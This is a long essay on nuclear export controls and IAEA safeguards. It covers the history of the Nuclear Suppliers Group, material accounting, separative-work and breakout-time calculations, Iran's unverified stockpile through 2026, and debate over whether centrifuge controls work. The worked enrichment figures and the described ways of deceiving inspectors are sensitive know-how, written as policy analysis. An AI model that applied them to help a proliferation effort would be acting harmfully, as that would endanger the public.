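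Enrichment was also becoming easier to do on a smaller scale. Researchers in the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands worked on centrifuges during the late 1950s. In 1960 the American government classified its work and asked the others to do the same, which delayed the technology's spread by about a decade. In 1970 the British, Dutch and West German governments signed a treaty to develop centrifuges together through the company Urenco. The Netherlands soon had one of the first enrichment plants in a country without nuclear weapons.

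### A treaty with a gap

By then most governments had negotiated a different kind of barrier. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Goldschmidt thought many of them accepted this unequal bargain because the treaty guaranteed their freedom to develop every civil nuclear technique. That guarantee later made it awkward to tell them to give up particular techniques.

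Under Article III of the treaty, a member may not supply fissile material, or equipment specially designed to produce or process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. In 1971 a group of exporting governments began to work out which equipment this covered. Claude Zangger, a Swiss academic, led the group, which became known as the Zangger Committee.

The committee produced a trigger list, so called because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's account of its origins, the committee also set three conditions for a sale. The buyer had to promise not to use the item for an explosive, accept IAEA safeguards, and impose the same terms on anyone it passed the item to. These conditions mattered for states outside the NPT, since members already had safeguards on all their nuclear work.

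The committee's work had two large gaps. It left out technology, meaning designs and know-how, because the treaty referred only to material and equipment. A company could not freely sell parts for an enrichment plant, but the list did not stop it from selling the instructions for building one. France, which had refused to sign the NPT, also took no part. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes an American report from March 1974 on the risk that France would sell listed items without safeguards and that its competitors would then stop following the list.

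### What India used

India, which had also stayed out of the NPT, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. It obtained the means of making the plutonium it needed from three places. The first was Canada, which had supplied a research reactor called CIRUS. (A summary in the National Security Archive's collection calls it a CANDU, Canada's type of power reactor.) CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so India did not need enrichment.

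A reactor of this kind does need heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The United States supplied the heavy water. India then extracted the plutonium from the used fuel in its own reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Mumbai.

Canada and the United States had both sold their goods to India for peaceful use, and India described its explosion as peaceful. That June, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, that US safeguards had been "lousy". Sharp asked how to stop the technology from spreading and what to tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear power, but Kissinger evidently had no answer.

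Of the three inputs, the reprocessing plant turned a research programme into a source of bomb material. It was also the hardest for foreign governments to withhold, because the chemistry had been public since Geneva. Canada could have refused to sell a reactor, but Atoms for Peace had promised reactors to the world. Officials who wanted to keep that promise and prevent another Indian test had to look at the enrichment and reprocessing plants that handle fuel before and after it goes through the reactor. Most countries with a few reactors can do without such plants, because they can buy these services from others.

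Two months before India's nuclear test, the March 1974 American report had already proposed talks with other suppliers about limits on reprocessing and enrichment technology, though the Nuclear Suppliers Group's official timeline begins with the test. The test certainly got ministers to pay attention to the issue.

### Seven governments in London

Kissinger approved the first steps on 3 June 1974 in National Security Decision Memorandum 255. It called for talks among suppliers on common principles for selling "sensitive enrichment technology or equipment". It also supported multinational enrichment and reprocessing plants, in the hope that countries with a share in one would not build their own. This loosely resembled the 1946 plan, but with joint ventures in place of a world authority.

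Kissinger had earlier dismissed the NPT and was a cautious convert. At a staff meeting in August, he said he didn't want the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". Any new nuclear power would threaten dozens of other countries before it threatened America, so he thought those countries should share the work. His advisers then offered him a choice between a large public conference and a small, discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters. He chose the small meeting, probably because it was easier to manage and more likely to reach agreement.

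The British, Canadian and Soviet governments accepted by December. The Soviet Union was not yet a major exporter but might become one. West Germany would take part only if all the main suppliers did, including France, and the Americans thought Japan was also waiting for France. A group without France, West Germany and Japan would have left buyers with plenty of other sellers.

French diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves that would gang up on countries outside the NPT. They also worried that France would be outvoted at the meeting and look like a "renegade" if it refused to go along. But France had reasons to join. It did not want more countries to have the bomb, it was investing in enrichment plants that would lose business if its customers built their own, and it depended on the United States for highly enriched uranium for its civil programme. Commercial interest and nonproliferation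 both gave France reason to limit the spread of enrichment plants, which made the talk of a cartel hard to dismiss.

The matter became urgent early in 1975, when the Americans learned that West Germany was about to sell nuclear technology to Brazil under what they considered loose safeguards. Kissinger gave the French foreign minister the assurances he wanted. The group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and its meetings would be confidential. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met in London on 25 April 1975. (NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* dates the first meeting to November, but by then the members were finishing their rules.)

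Canada wanted suppliers to require full-scope safeguards, but they gave up the idea to secure French participation. Under full-scope safeguards, a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, including those it built itself. At the time, inspectors usually saw only what the supplier had sold. France objected that full-scope safeguards would impose the NPT on countries that, like France, had declined to join it. It suggested that safeguards should instead follow any material made in an exported facility. Under that rule, inspectors could have followed plutonium from CIRUS into India's own reprocessing plant, but a country could still have run a separate, home-built programme without any inspection. The United States had originally supported full-scope safeguards, but Kissinger would not isolate the French, and Canada gave way.

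The seven suppliers agreed on guidelines in November 1975. They attached a trigger list based on the Zangger Committee's and added technology, including the know-how for running a centrifuge plant. A buyer of anything on the list had to accept IAEA safeguards, protect the goods against theft and promise not to make nuclear explosives. Suppliers would consult one another about sensitive cases.

The guidelines called for "restraint" in enrichment and reprocessing exports but did not forbid them, and each government decided for itself what restraint meant. The American delegation had proposed requiring suppliers to help run any enrichment or reprocessing plant they exported. Others strongly opposed this, and the final text only encouraged it. The guidelines were not a treaty and had no force in international law.

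George Vest, a State Department official who had done much of the negotiating, wrote to Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements between suppliers and buyers and put France and West Germany on record as willing to restrict sensitive technology. But he said they would not prevent "indigenous" development, in which a country builds its own plants with its own people.

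Any export control has this limit because a government can refuse to sell only what a buyer has to import. Vest's point applied to the case that had brought the suppliers together, since India had built its own reprocessing plant. An export rule therefore works best when few countries have mastered the technology, and it can lose its effect as more of them learn. In 1975 enrichment met that condition much better than reprocessing did.

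### From restraint to rules

The group doubled its membership in 1976 by adding Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The United States asked for a lasting restriction on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. France supported the idea, but West Germany was uneasy because of its contract with Brazil. When the Carter administration revived the demand for full-scope safeguards in 1977, both countries refused, and France talked of leaving the group.

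By then the group's secrecy had also become a problem, because it encouraged developing countries to suspect that rich exporters had formed a cartel. The members agreed to send the guidelines to the IAEA, which published them in February 1978. They could not agree on what to do next and stopped meeting that year.

Goldschmidt, speaking the same month, thought the new restrictions were creating the distrust they were supposed to cure. Countries had accepted the NPT in return for open access to technology, and suppliers were changing the terms, sometimes in the middle of a contract. He represented France on the IAEA's board, and France had plants and services to sell. Still, a buyer that can no longer count on its suppliers does have more reason to build its own plant.

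The guidelines stayed in use while the group was inactive. Their most obvious defect was that the trigger list covered only goods made for nuclear work. Much of the equipment in an enrichment plant is dual-use, meaning it also has ordinary industrial uses. In 1978 and 1979 British officials discovered that A. Q. Khan's network was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that centrifuge plants need but the list did not cover. The United States pressed other members to block particular shipments to countries such as Pakistan, but the members had no common rule.

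Members began meeting again in 1991, after the Gulf War had exposed how much of Iraq's hidden programme relied on imported dual-use goods. At Warsaw in 1992 they adopted a second set of guidelines covering 67 categories of such items, including machine tools and lasers. A supplier that refuses a sale is supposed to tell the others, so that the buyer can't try the next country. At the same meeting the members made full-scope safeguards a condition for new sales of trigger-list items to states without nuclear weapons. France, the main opponent of that condition in the 1970s, joined the NPT that year.

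According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, a buyer of goods on the nuclear list needs safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, while a buyer of goods on the dual-use list needs them only at the facility that will receive the item. A stricter rule for dual-use goods such as machine tools would have affected a great deal of ordinary trade.

Later changes gave suppliers more reasons to refuse. In 1994 the group agreed that a supplier should approve a transfer only if satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even when the buyer belonged to the NPT. Iraq had belonged to the NPT throughout its secret weapons programme. In 2004 the group agreed to control unlisted goods too if a buyer might want them for a nuclear explosive.

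The group now has 48 members and still relies on them to comply voluntarily. In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India, and the group could not stop it, although 32 of the then 34 members had declared that the shipment would contradict Russia's commitments. In 2008 the group itself exempted India from the full-scope rule.

For more than thirty years, the guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing relied mainly on the word "restraint". In 2011, at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, the members replaced it with specific criteria that a buyer of such technology must meet, including NPT membership and safeguards on all its nuclear activities. A year later, in Seattle, they added a paragraph on helping countries get nuclear fuel. A country that can rely on buying its fuel has less need for an enrichment plant, as American officials had understood when they undercut the European project in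 the 1950s.

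## How is fissile material measured and watched?

The suppliers' rules make IAEA safeguards a condition of sale, so the rules depend on what inspectors can find out. In a state that has opened all its nuclear work to them, inspectors look for missing declared material, secret production inside declared plants, and any nuclear material or activities that the government never declared. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA promises credible but not absolute assurance, and it relies on the risk of early detection to deter governments.

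Some material falls outside the system. Full safeguards start only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they don't cover mining. A government may withdraw material from inspection to fuel naval reactors if it agrees terms with the agency. In the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, inspectors choose which facilities to visit from a list the government provides.

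### How much and how soon

The agency judges how much missing material would matter by the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, which means about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment or about 42 kg at 60%. For uranium enriched below 20%, which needs further enrichment, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235. These quantities allow for losses in processing. They stay the same from year to year, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve.

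How quickly inspectors need to notice a loss depends on how much work the material still needs. The agency estimates how long a state would take to turn each form into finished metal parts for a weapon. It assumes that the state has already built the workshops, practised with substitutes and made all the other components. The timeliness goals, which set how often inspectors check, roughly follow these estimates:

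| Material | Time to make metal parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unused plutonium or HEU in other forms, such as oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20%, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For metal, the detection goal allows more time than the estimated conversion time. A well-prepared government could take plutonium metal the day after an inspection and have finished weapon parts weeks before the next one. Inspectors can visit more often where they are worried. In Iran, they carried out near-daily inspections before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

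### Keeping the books

The basic method is bookkeeping. A plant's operator records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves, and from time to time measures what is there. Inspectors check the records and repeat some of the measurements. They then look at the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in used fuel, ships 7,900 kg and has 570 kg left at the end. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg, nearly four significant quantities.

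A gap like that would be alarming at a power station, where the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. In a reprocessing plant, the plutonium is in solution for much of the time, so operators have to calculate the amount from the volume in each tank and the concentration in a sample. Some of the plutonium also sticks to equipment or leaves with the waste. AI chips are countable, like fuel assemblies, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry for them.

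A plant that reprocessed 800 tonnes of ordinary power-reactor fuel a year would separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium. With a measurement uncertainty of 1%, the year's balance is uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore can't treat 30 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) as evidence of theft, or a MUF of zero as proof that nothing is missing.

Only a very large loss stands out against this background. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, a plant with no theft will show a MUF of more than 80 kg, in either direction, about one year in three. To limit false accusations to at most one year in twenty, inspectors must ignore any MUF below about 130 kg. A theft would have to be about 260 kg, enough for more than 30 weapons by the agency's measure, to have a 95% chance of pushing the MUF above that threshold.

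Closing the books more often makes sudden thefts easier to detect, because a month's production is about 670 kg and a 1% measurement error on that is less than one significant quantity. It helps less against a thief who takes a little at a time. A scale that always reads slightly high will be wrong in the same direction every month, so over the year its errors add up to the same 80 kg.

### Seals, cameras and swipes

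Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supplement accounting records with physical checks. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. If it is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras record what happens in storage halls between visits. As long as the seals and cameras work, the IAEA has what it calls continuity of knowledge. If it loses that continuity, it has to find and measure the material again.

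Inspectors need more than one method because a government could cheat in several ways. The glossary's examples include falsifying records, putting dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, and borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Measuring a sample of the assemblies can expose dummies, and visits at short notice make borrowing harder. States must also supply design information for each plant, and inspectors compare it with the building, since an undeclared room or pipe could let material bypass the measuring points.

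Environmental sampling can detect work that an operator left out of its records. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories search the cloth for microscopic particles and measure their isotopes. In January 2023, inspectors took samples at Fordow, an underground Iranian enrichment plant, that contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7%. Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. It blamed unintended fluctuations, and the agency later said that its information was not inconsistent with this explanation. Particles can show that someone enriched uranium to a certain level, but not how much of it they made.

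These methods work best at places that inspectors already know about. In the 1990s, after some states under full safeguards were found to have done undeclared nuclear work, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it has to tell the agency more, including about its uranium mines, and let inspectors into more places. The agency says little about whether a country without the protocol has hidden plants.

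### Separative work

An enrichment plant can worry neighbouring countries even when its records account for all its uranium, because its owner could decide to make weapon material with it. How fast that could happen depends on the plant's capacity, and the standard measure of capacity is the separative work unit (SWU). Analysts don't use tonnes of uranium because enriching a tonne slightly takes much less work than enriching it to 90%.

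The calculation gives each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on *x*, the share of uranium-235 in it (ln is the natural logarithm):

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium gets closer to being all one isotope or all the other. A plant takes in feed and splits it into enriched product and depleted tails. The separative work is the total value that comes out minus the value that went in, with all masses in kilograms:

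SWU = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)

Making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium at 0.711%, with 0.3% left in the tails, takes about 218 kg of feed and leaves 217 kg of tails. These amounts follow from the fact that the uranium-235 in the feed must equal the total in the product and tails. The values per kilogram are 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass, then adding the product and tails and subtracting the feed, gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 (calculated with less rounding), or about 193 SWU. One significant quantity is 27.8 kg of this product, which requires about 5,400 SWU and 6 tonnes of natural uranium.

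Commercial plants work on a much larger scale. Zhang (2026), in *China to operate two more large enrichment plants*, estimates that each of the two new plants will have a capacity of 1.5 to 2 million SWU a year. For a plant of that size, 5,400 SWU is about a day's work. This compares only the amount of work, since China already has nuclear weapons and a plant set up for reactor fuel can't switch to weapon material overnight. Zhang also assumes that a typical reactor needs about 130,000 SWU a year for each gigawatt of capacity, which is as much work as producing 24 significant quantities.

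An enrichment plant with a capacity of 5,400 SWU a year could meet only about 4% of a one-gigawatt reactor's needs, so no power company would want it. But it could produce enough material for a bomb every year. Inspectors searching for a hidden enrichment plant may therefore be looking for something far smaller than any commercial plant.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon from its current stocks and plants. It is roughly the remaining separative work divided by the available enrichment capacity. A state can shorten it by adding capacity or by stockpiling partly enriched uranium, for which much of the work is already done.

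Uranium enriched to 5% has already had about two-thirds of the work required to bring its uranium-235 to 90%, by the formula above and with the same tails. The share is nearly nine-tenths at 20% enrichment and more than 97% at 60%. A plant that takes a year to make one significant quantity from natural uranium might take only about a week if it starts with uranium at 60%.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) estimated that in November 2024 Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon in a week or less, using only part of its stock of uranium enriched to 60% and four groups of advanced centrifuges. The institute, a private research group in Washington, counts 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one weapon, slightly less than the quantity the IAEA uses. It warned that the agency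 might not notice such a move promptly if Iran delayed inspectors' access.

After breaking out, a state still has to build the bomb. The agency estimates that making the metal parts takes another one to three weeks even if the state has prepared everything, and the rest of the weapon may take much longer. But inspectors are far more likely to catch the state while the uranium is still in a plant they visit.

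### Are the significant quantities too high?

Critics have argued for decades that the agency's figures are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the agency's figure of 8 kg, and later designs needed even less. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the agency should cut its figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about one-eighth of their existing levels.

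Defenders of the figures usually say they describe a first weapon by an inexperienced state, which would lose some material in processing and want a margin for error. That is plausible for a newcomer, but less convincing for a state that has worked on weapon designs for years or had help from abroad. The figure for natural uranium also looks high. The agency counts 10 tonnes as one significant quantity, but by the calculation above only 6 are needed. Losses could explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

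At a large reprocessing plant, a lower figure would change little. The balance would still be uncertain by 80 kg, which inspectors would count as eighty significant quantities instead of ten. A lower figure would matter more for laboratories and research reactors that hold a few kilograms, because under the current figure a whole site may hold less than one significant quantity. Inspectors would have to visit these sites more often, at member governments' expense. The critics seem right about the physics, but the figures also serve to divide a limited number of inspectors among many sites, and stricter figures would achieve little without more inspectors.

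### Iran's missing balance

When Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026). Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The stock contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Iran also had about 8,600 kg of uranium enriched to lower levels, including 184 kg at up to 20%.

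The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for their return. By November inspectors had visited some of the 13 facilities that had not been hit, but none of the seven that had, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). Iran also had to give the agency a special report on the location and condition of its material, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran never delivered the report, and on 20 November it cancelled the September agreement.

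The agency then had to rely largely on satellite pictures. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its 20% and 60% uranium. The pictures couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked to check the material in the tunnels, but Iran refused. At the end of the month the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped altogether. When they resumed in June, inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power station.

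On 17 June of that year, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would deal with Iran's stock, for example by diluting it in Iran under the agency's supervision. Dilution would have undone much of the separative work and lengthened the breakout time. Donald Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the agency's report of 13 November, describes these events. In September the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

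In the agency's latest report, from November, Director General Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". Inspectors can't rule out diversion, but this isn't a finding that Iran has diverted anything. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported earlier in the year that the agency and Western governments believed most of the 60% stock was intact.

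Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with any confidence, because outsiders know neither its stock of enriched uranium nor its enrichment capacity. In February 2021, the IAEA lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges. Its inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due there the next day, when the bombing started. They still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

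Iran argues that it can't open sites that its enemies are threatening to bomb. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency couldn't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, but he also maintains that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

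If inspectors get back in, they will have a good figure for the opening stock but will have to establish the closing stock from what they can find. Some of the uranium may be under rubble or in damaged containers, so a shortfall could have an innocent explanation. Even a fairly small shortfall could matter, because about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, less than a tenth of the missing stock, is one significant quantity.

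## How well did the material controls work?

When George Vest warned in 1975 that export rules would not stop a country from building its own plants, six states had exploded a nuclear device and Israel had built weapons without announcing them. Since then, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa gave its up. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has built or stolen a nuclear weapon.

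The NPT's record looks good too. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counted only nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work. He wrote that all but Iraq and Syria had given it up well short of a weapon. His count seems to leave out North Korea, which bought enrichment technology while it was a member, then left the treaty and tested a bomb.

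Supply controls could make a difference only where a government wanted a bomb and would otherwise have got one, or got one sooner. Many governments never wanted one enough. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist, writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany all explored the idea and went no further, apparently because they had no clear reason to. Fourteen states had enrichment plants when James Acton wrote *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, and several of them, including Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, have no nuclear weapons.

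The same difficulty affects any claim that the NPT limited proliferation. As CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains, a country may have joined because it had no plans for a bomb, or it may have dropped its plans because it joined. Membership alone doesn't show which of these happened.

Export controls have even less to do with the absence of nuclear terrorism. A terrorist group would have to steal fissile material or buy it from a thief, and Acton describes the guarding of material as largely separate from the rules on trade between states. If anything has prevented nuclear terrorism, it is more likely to be good physical security, or a shortage of capable groups that tried, than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules.

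### Four governments that wanted the bomb

Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and North Korea are more informative, because all four tried to get nuclear weapons while other governments tried to stop them.

Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme relied on stolen centrifuge designs. According to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, India's 1974 explosion prompted A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working on Urenco's centrifuges in the Netherlands, to copy the blueprints. He took them home and used his European contacts to build the plant that fuelled Pakistan's first bomb. Secrecy and export controls were supposed to prevent this. Centrifuge designs had been secret since 1960, but an employee could copy them, and the suppliers' trigger list left out the ordinary industrial parts that Khan's buyers could use.

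The stolen drawings were less useful than they seemed, because they were incomplete and described a complicated centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler machine in favour of Khan's, which took six years to get right. Montgomery cites an estimate that programmes developing simple centrifuges on their own took two years on average. Pakistan also had help from China, which supplied highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986, according to Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009). China belonged to neither the NPT nor the suppliers' group, so it was not bound by their rules. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, and outside pressure has not ended the programme.

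Iraq was an NPT member, so it faced inspections of its declared plants as well as export controls. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor, then the centre of the Iraqi programme. Over the next ten years Iraq tried at least four ways of enriching uranium before it settled on a fifth, and spent billions of dollars without getting a weapon. Its centrifuge project, begun in 1987, made little progress until several disaffected German engineers helped it build a version of an old Urenco design. Export controls did not stop the engineers or the Western firms that sold Iraq equipment. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the programme. Export controls probably made Iraq's purchases slower and more expensive, but nobody can say by how much, because the programme was also badly run.

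From about 1987 to 2002, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and they included a weapon design in the Libyan order. Khan later said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how." Libya could not make the parts itself, so it had to import them, and by 2000 American and British intelligence knew about the shipments. In 2003 they tracked a consignment from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and had the ship intercepted. Libya agreed to abandon its programme and accept inspections, and centrifuge parts went to Oak Ridge, as the Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age* describes.

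Libya is the best case for the controls, but they were not the only reason it gave up its programme. Export rules had pushed Libya onto a black market that spies had penetrated. Montgomery thinks Libya may also have wanted the programme partly as something to bargain away, which would have made its government easier to persuade than most.

In North Korea, the IAEA was monitoring a small reactor and a reprocessing plant. In late December 2002 the government announced that it would expel the last two inspectors, and then did so. With the inspectors gone, it could separate plutonium from the stored fuel perhaps within months, according to the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program*. It announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and it tested a plutonium bomb in 2006. Safeguards had given other governments warning, but the warning was useful only if they could agree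 on a response.

North Korea's second route, enrichment, shows what a more capable customer could do with Khan's goods. North Korea chose a better centrifuge than Iran and Libya had, and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Before that, it had ordered aluminium tubes in sizes that pointed to centrifuges, and Montgomery believes governments could have used those orders to constrain the programme if they had handled them better. In his introduction to *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a 2014 collection he edited, Henry Sokolski likewise complains that Washington acted very late on intelligence about North Korean enrichment and held back what it knew about Khan.

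### Kemp's argument

All four governments bought or stole technology, but R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, thinks it is wrong to conclude from this that better controls would have stopped them. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that exporters could withhold.

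Kemp argues that studying only the latest scandals, involving Pakistan, Libya and Iran, makes the spread of centrifuges look like a smuggling problem, although many other countries with centrifuge programmes bought nothing from smugglers. He therefore compared about twenty national programmes. He interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and examined what the machine requires, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He also used once-secret American and British government studies.

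Austrian and German scientists captured by the Soviet army helped develop a successful centrifuge by 1953. They went home in 1956 knowing its basic principles, and within about a year the idea had reached West Germany, the Netherlands and American intelligence. The United States then hired one of them, Gernot Zippe, to reproduce the machine, and published his reports between 1958 and 1960. Officials doubted that the design had much potential and found it awkward to classify a foreigner's work.

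By the time the United States persuaded its allies to keep centrifuge research secret in 1960, the reports were already in libraries. Programmes followed in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil, most of them drawing on Zippe's work. Kemp counts nine countries with successful programmes by the end of the 1960s. This suggests that secrecy delayed the technology by less than the decade or so it is sometimes credited with, although it may have kept the better designs from spreading.

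In a chapter of Sokolski's collection, Kemp reports that groups of 10 to 20 engineers had built prototype centrifuges in one or two years. Of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 17 began with small, simple machines that export restrictions do not effectively control, and 14 developed them to a level suitable for weapons without foreign assistance. (Jenkins gives the last figure as 13, and press accounts of the study mention 21 programmes.) Kemp thinks the foreign help that others received often did little good. Pakistan, Iran, China, India, South Africa and Brazil had all started before it arrived, and he believes they had already succeeded or almost certainly would have done so without it. He makes an exception for the German engineers who went to South Africa and Iraq, whose advice was sound and came early enough to save time.

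Kemp's explanation is that the requirements for a bomb stayed the same while manufacturing improved around the world. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces his comparison of two plants. Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its wartime peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant able to make enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Such a plant would also be hard to find. *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (National Security Archive, 2012) records that American officials foresaw this as early as 1960, although they expected the builders to face complex technical problems.

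Kemp argues that if governments can't control centrifuges, they have to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons. Some states feel threatened, so he says other governments should try to reduce the threat. Others want status, so he recommends a stronger taboo that would make people despise a leader who seeks nuclear weapons. He cites chemical weapons as a precedent and adds that the United States would need to reexamine how useful its own arsenal is. He doesn't want to abolish export controls, which still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and hinder other routes to a bomb, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

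A country that can build a good prototype centrifuge, though, may still be unable to keep a whole plant of them running and turn its output into a weapon. Kemp's judgement that 14 countries reached a suitable level is about their machines, and few of those countries went on to make bomb material. His sample also consists of countries that succeeded in acquiring centrifuges, so we can't use it to estimate how many others would fail. Australia, Sweden, Italy and Japan were not typical developing countries either. Kemp's extension from their experience to "nearly all states" depends on his argument that ordinary engineering has caught up, which is plausible but harder to check than the history.

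Acton estimates that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale would cost at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen designs, which is much more than Kemp's $20 million. The two estimates may cover different things, since Kemp's is a minimum for a small plant and Acton's includes developing the technology. Most governments could afford either amount.

### What the controls may still achieve

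Kemp admits that one barrier remains, because a state must know how to run a research programme. He thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed for this reason. Montgomery, who gives this barrier more weight, argues that dictators who rule through personal loyalty seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other leaders but succeed less often, because they manage the work badly. Governments that look for foreign help also tend to be least able to use it. This supports Kemp's view that export controls were not the main obstacle, but it also gives them a purpose, since a disorganised programme suffers most when it can't simply buy what it needs.

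Jenkins, who broadly agrees with Kemp, sees the controls as a hurdle that slows states down. A state that can't import a working plant has to develop its own and find out for itself why the machines break. Suppliers have guarded the best designs fairly closely. Even in France and the United States, operators of enrichment plants that use Urenco centrifuges run them as sealed "black boxes" without learning the classified details.

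Controls can also make a secret programme easier to detect. Khan's customers all wanted the same parts, so an intelligence agency that understood one programme knew what to look for in the others. According to Montgomery, knowledge of the equipment also helped governments sabotage Iranian enrichment, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. He calls the spread of Khan's centrifuges a net success for nonproliferation, because the machines slowed their buyers down and made them easier to detect.

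That seems too generous, because it assumes that the buyers would otherwise have promptly built simpler machines on their own, which is doubtful for Libya. Pakistan got its bomb anyway, and Khan's technology probably let North Korea build a larger arsenal. The delay in Pakistan also came from bad drawings, which export officials had not planned. The benefit for detection depends on states continuing to import. A government that accepted Kemp's view of how easy the job is and used its own workshops would leave far fewer invoices, although Montgomery notes that heat from an enrichment building probably helped outsiders find one secret North Korean site.

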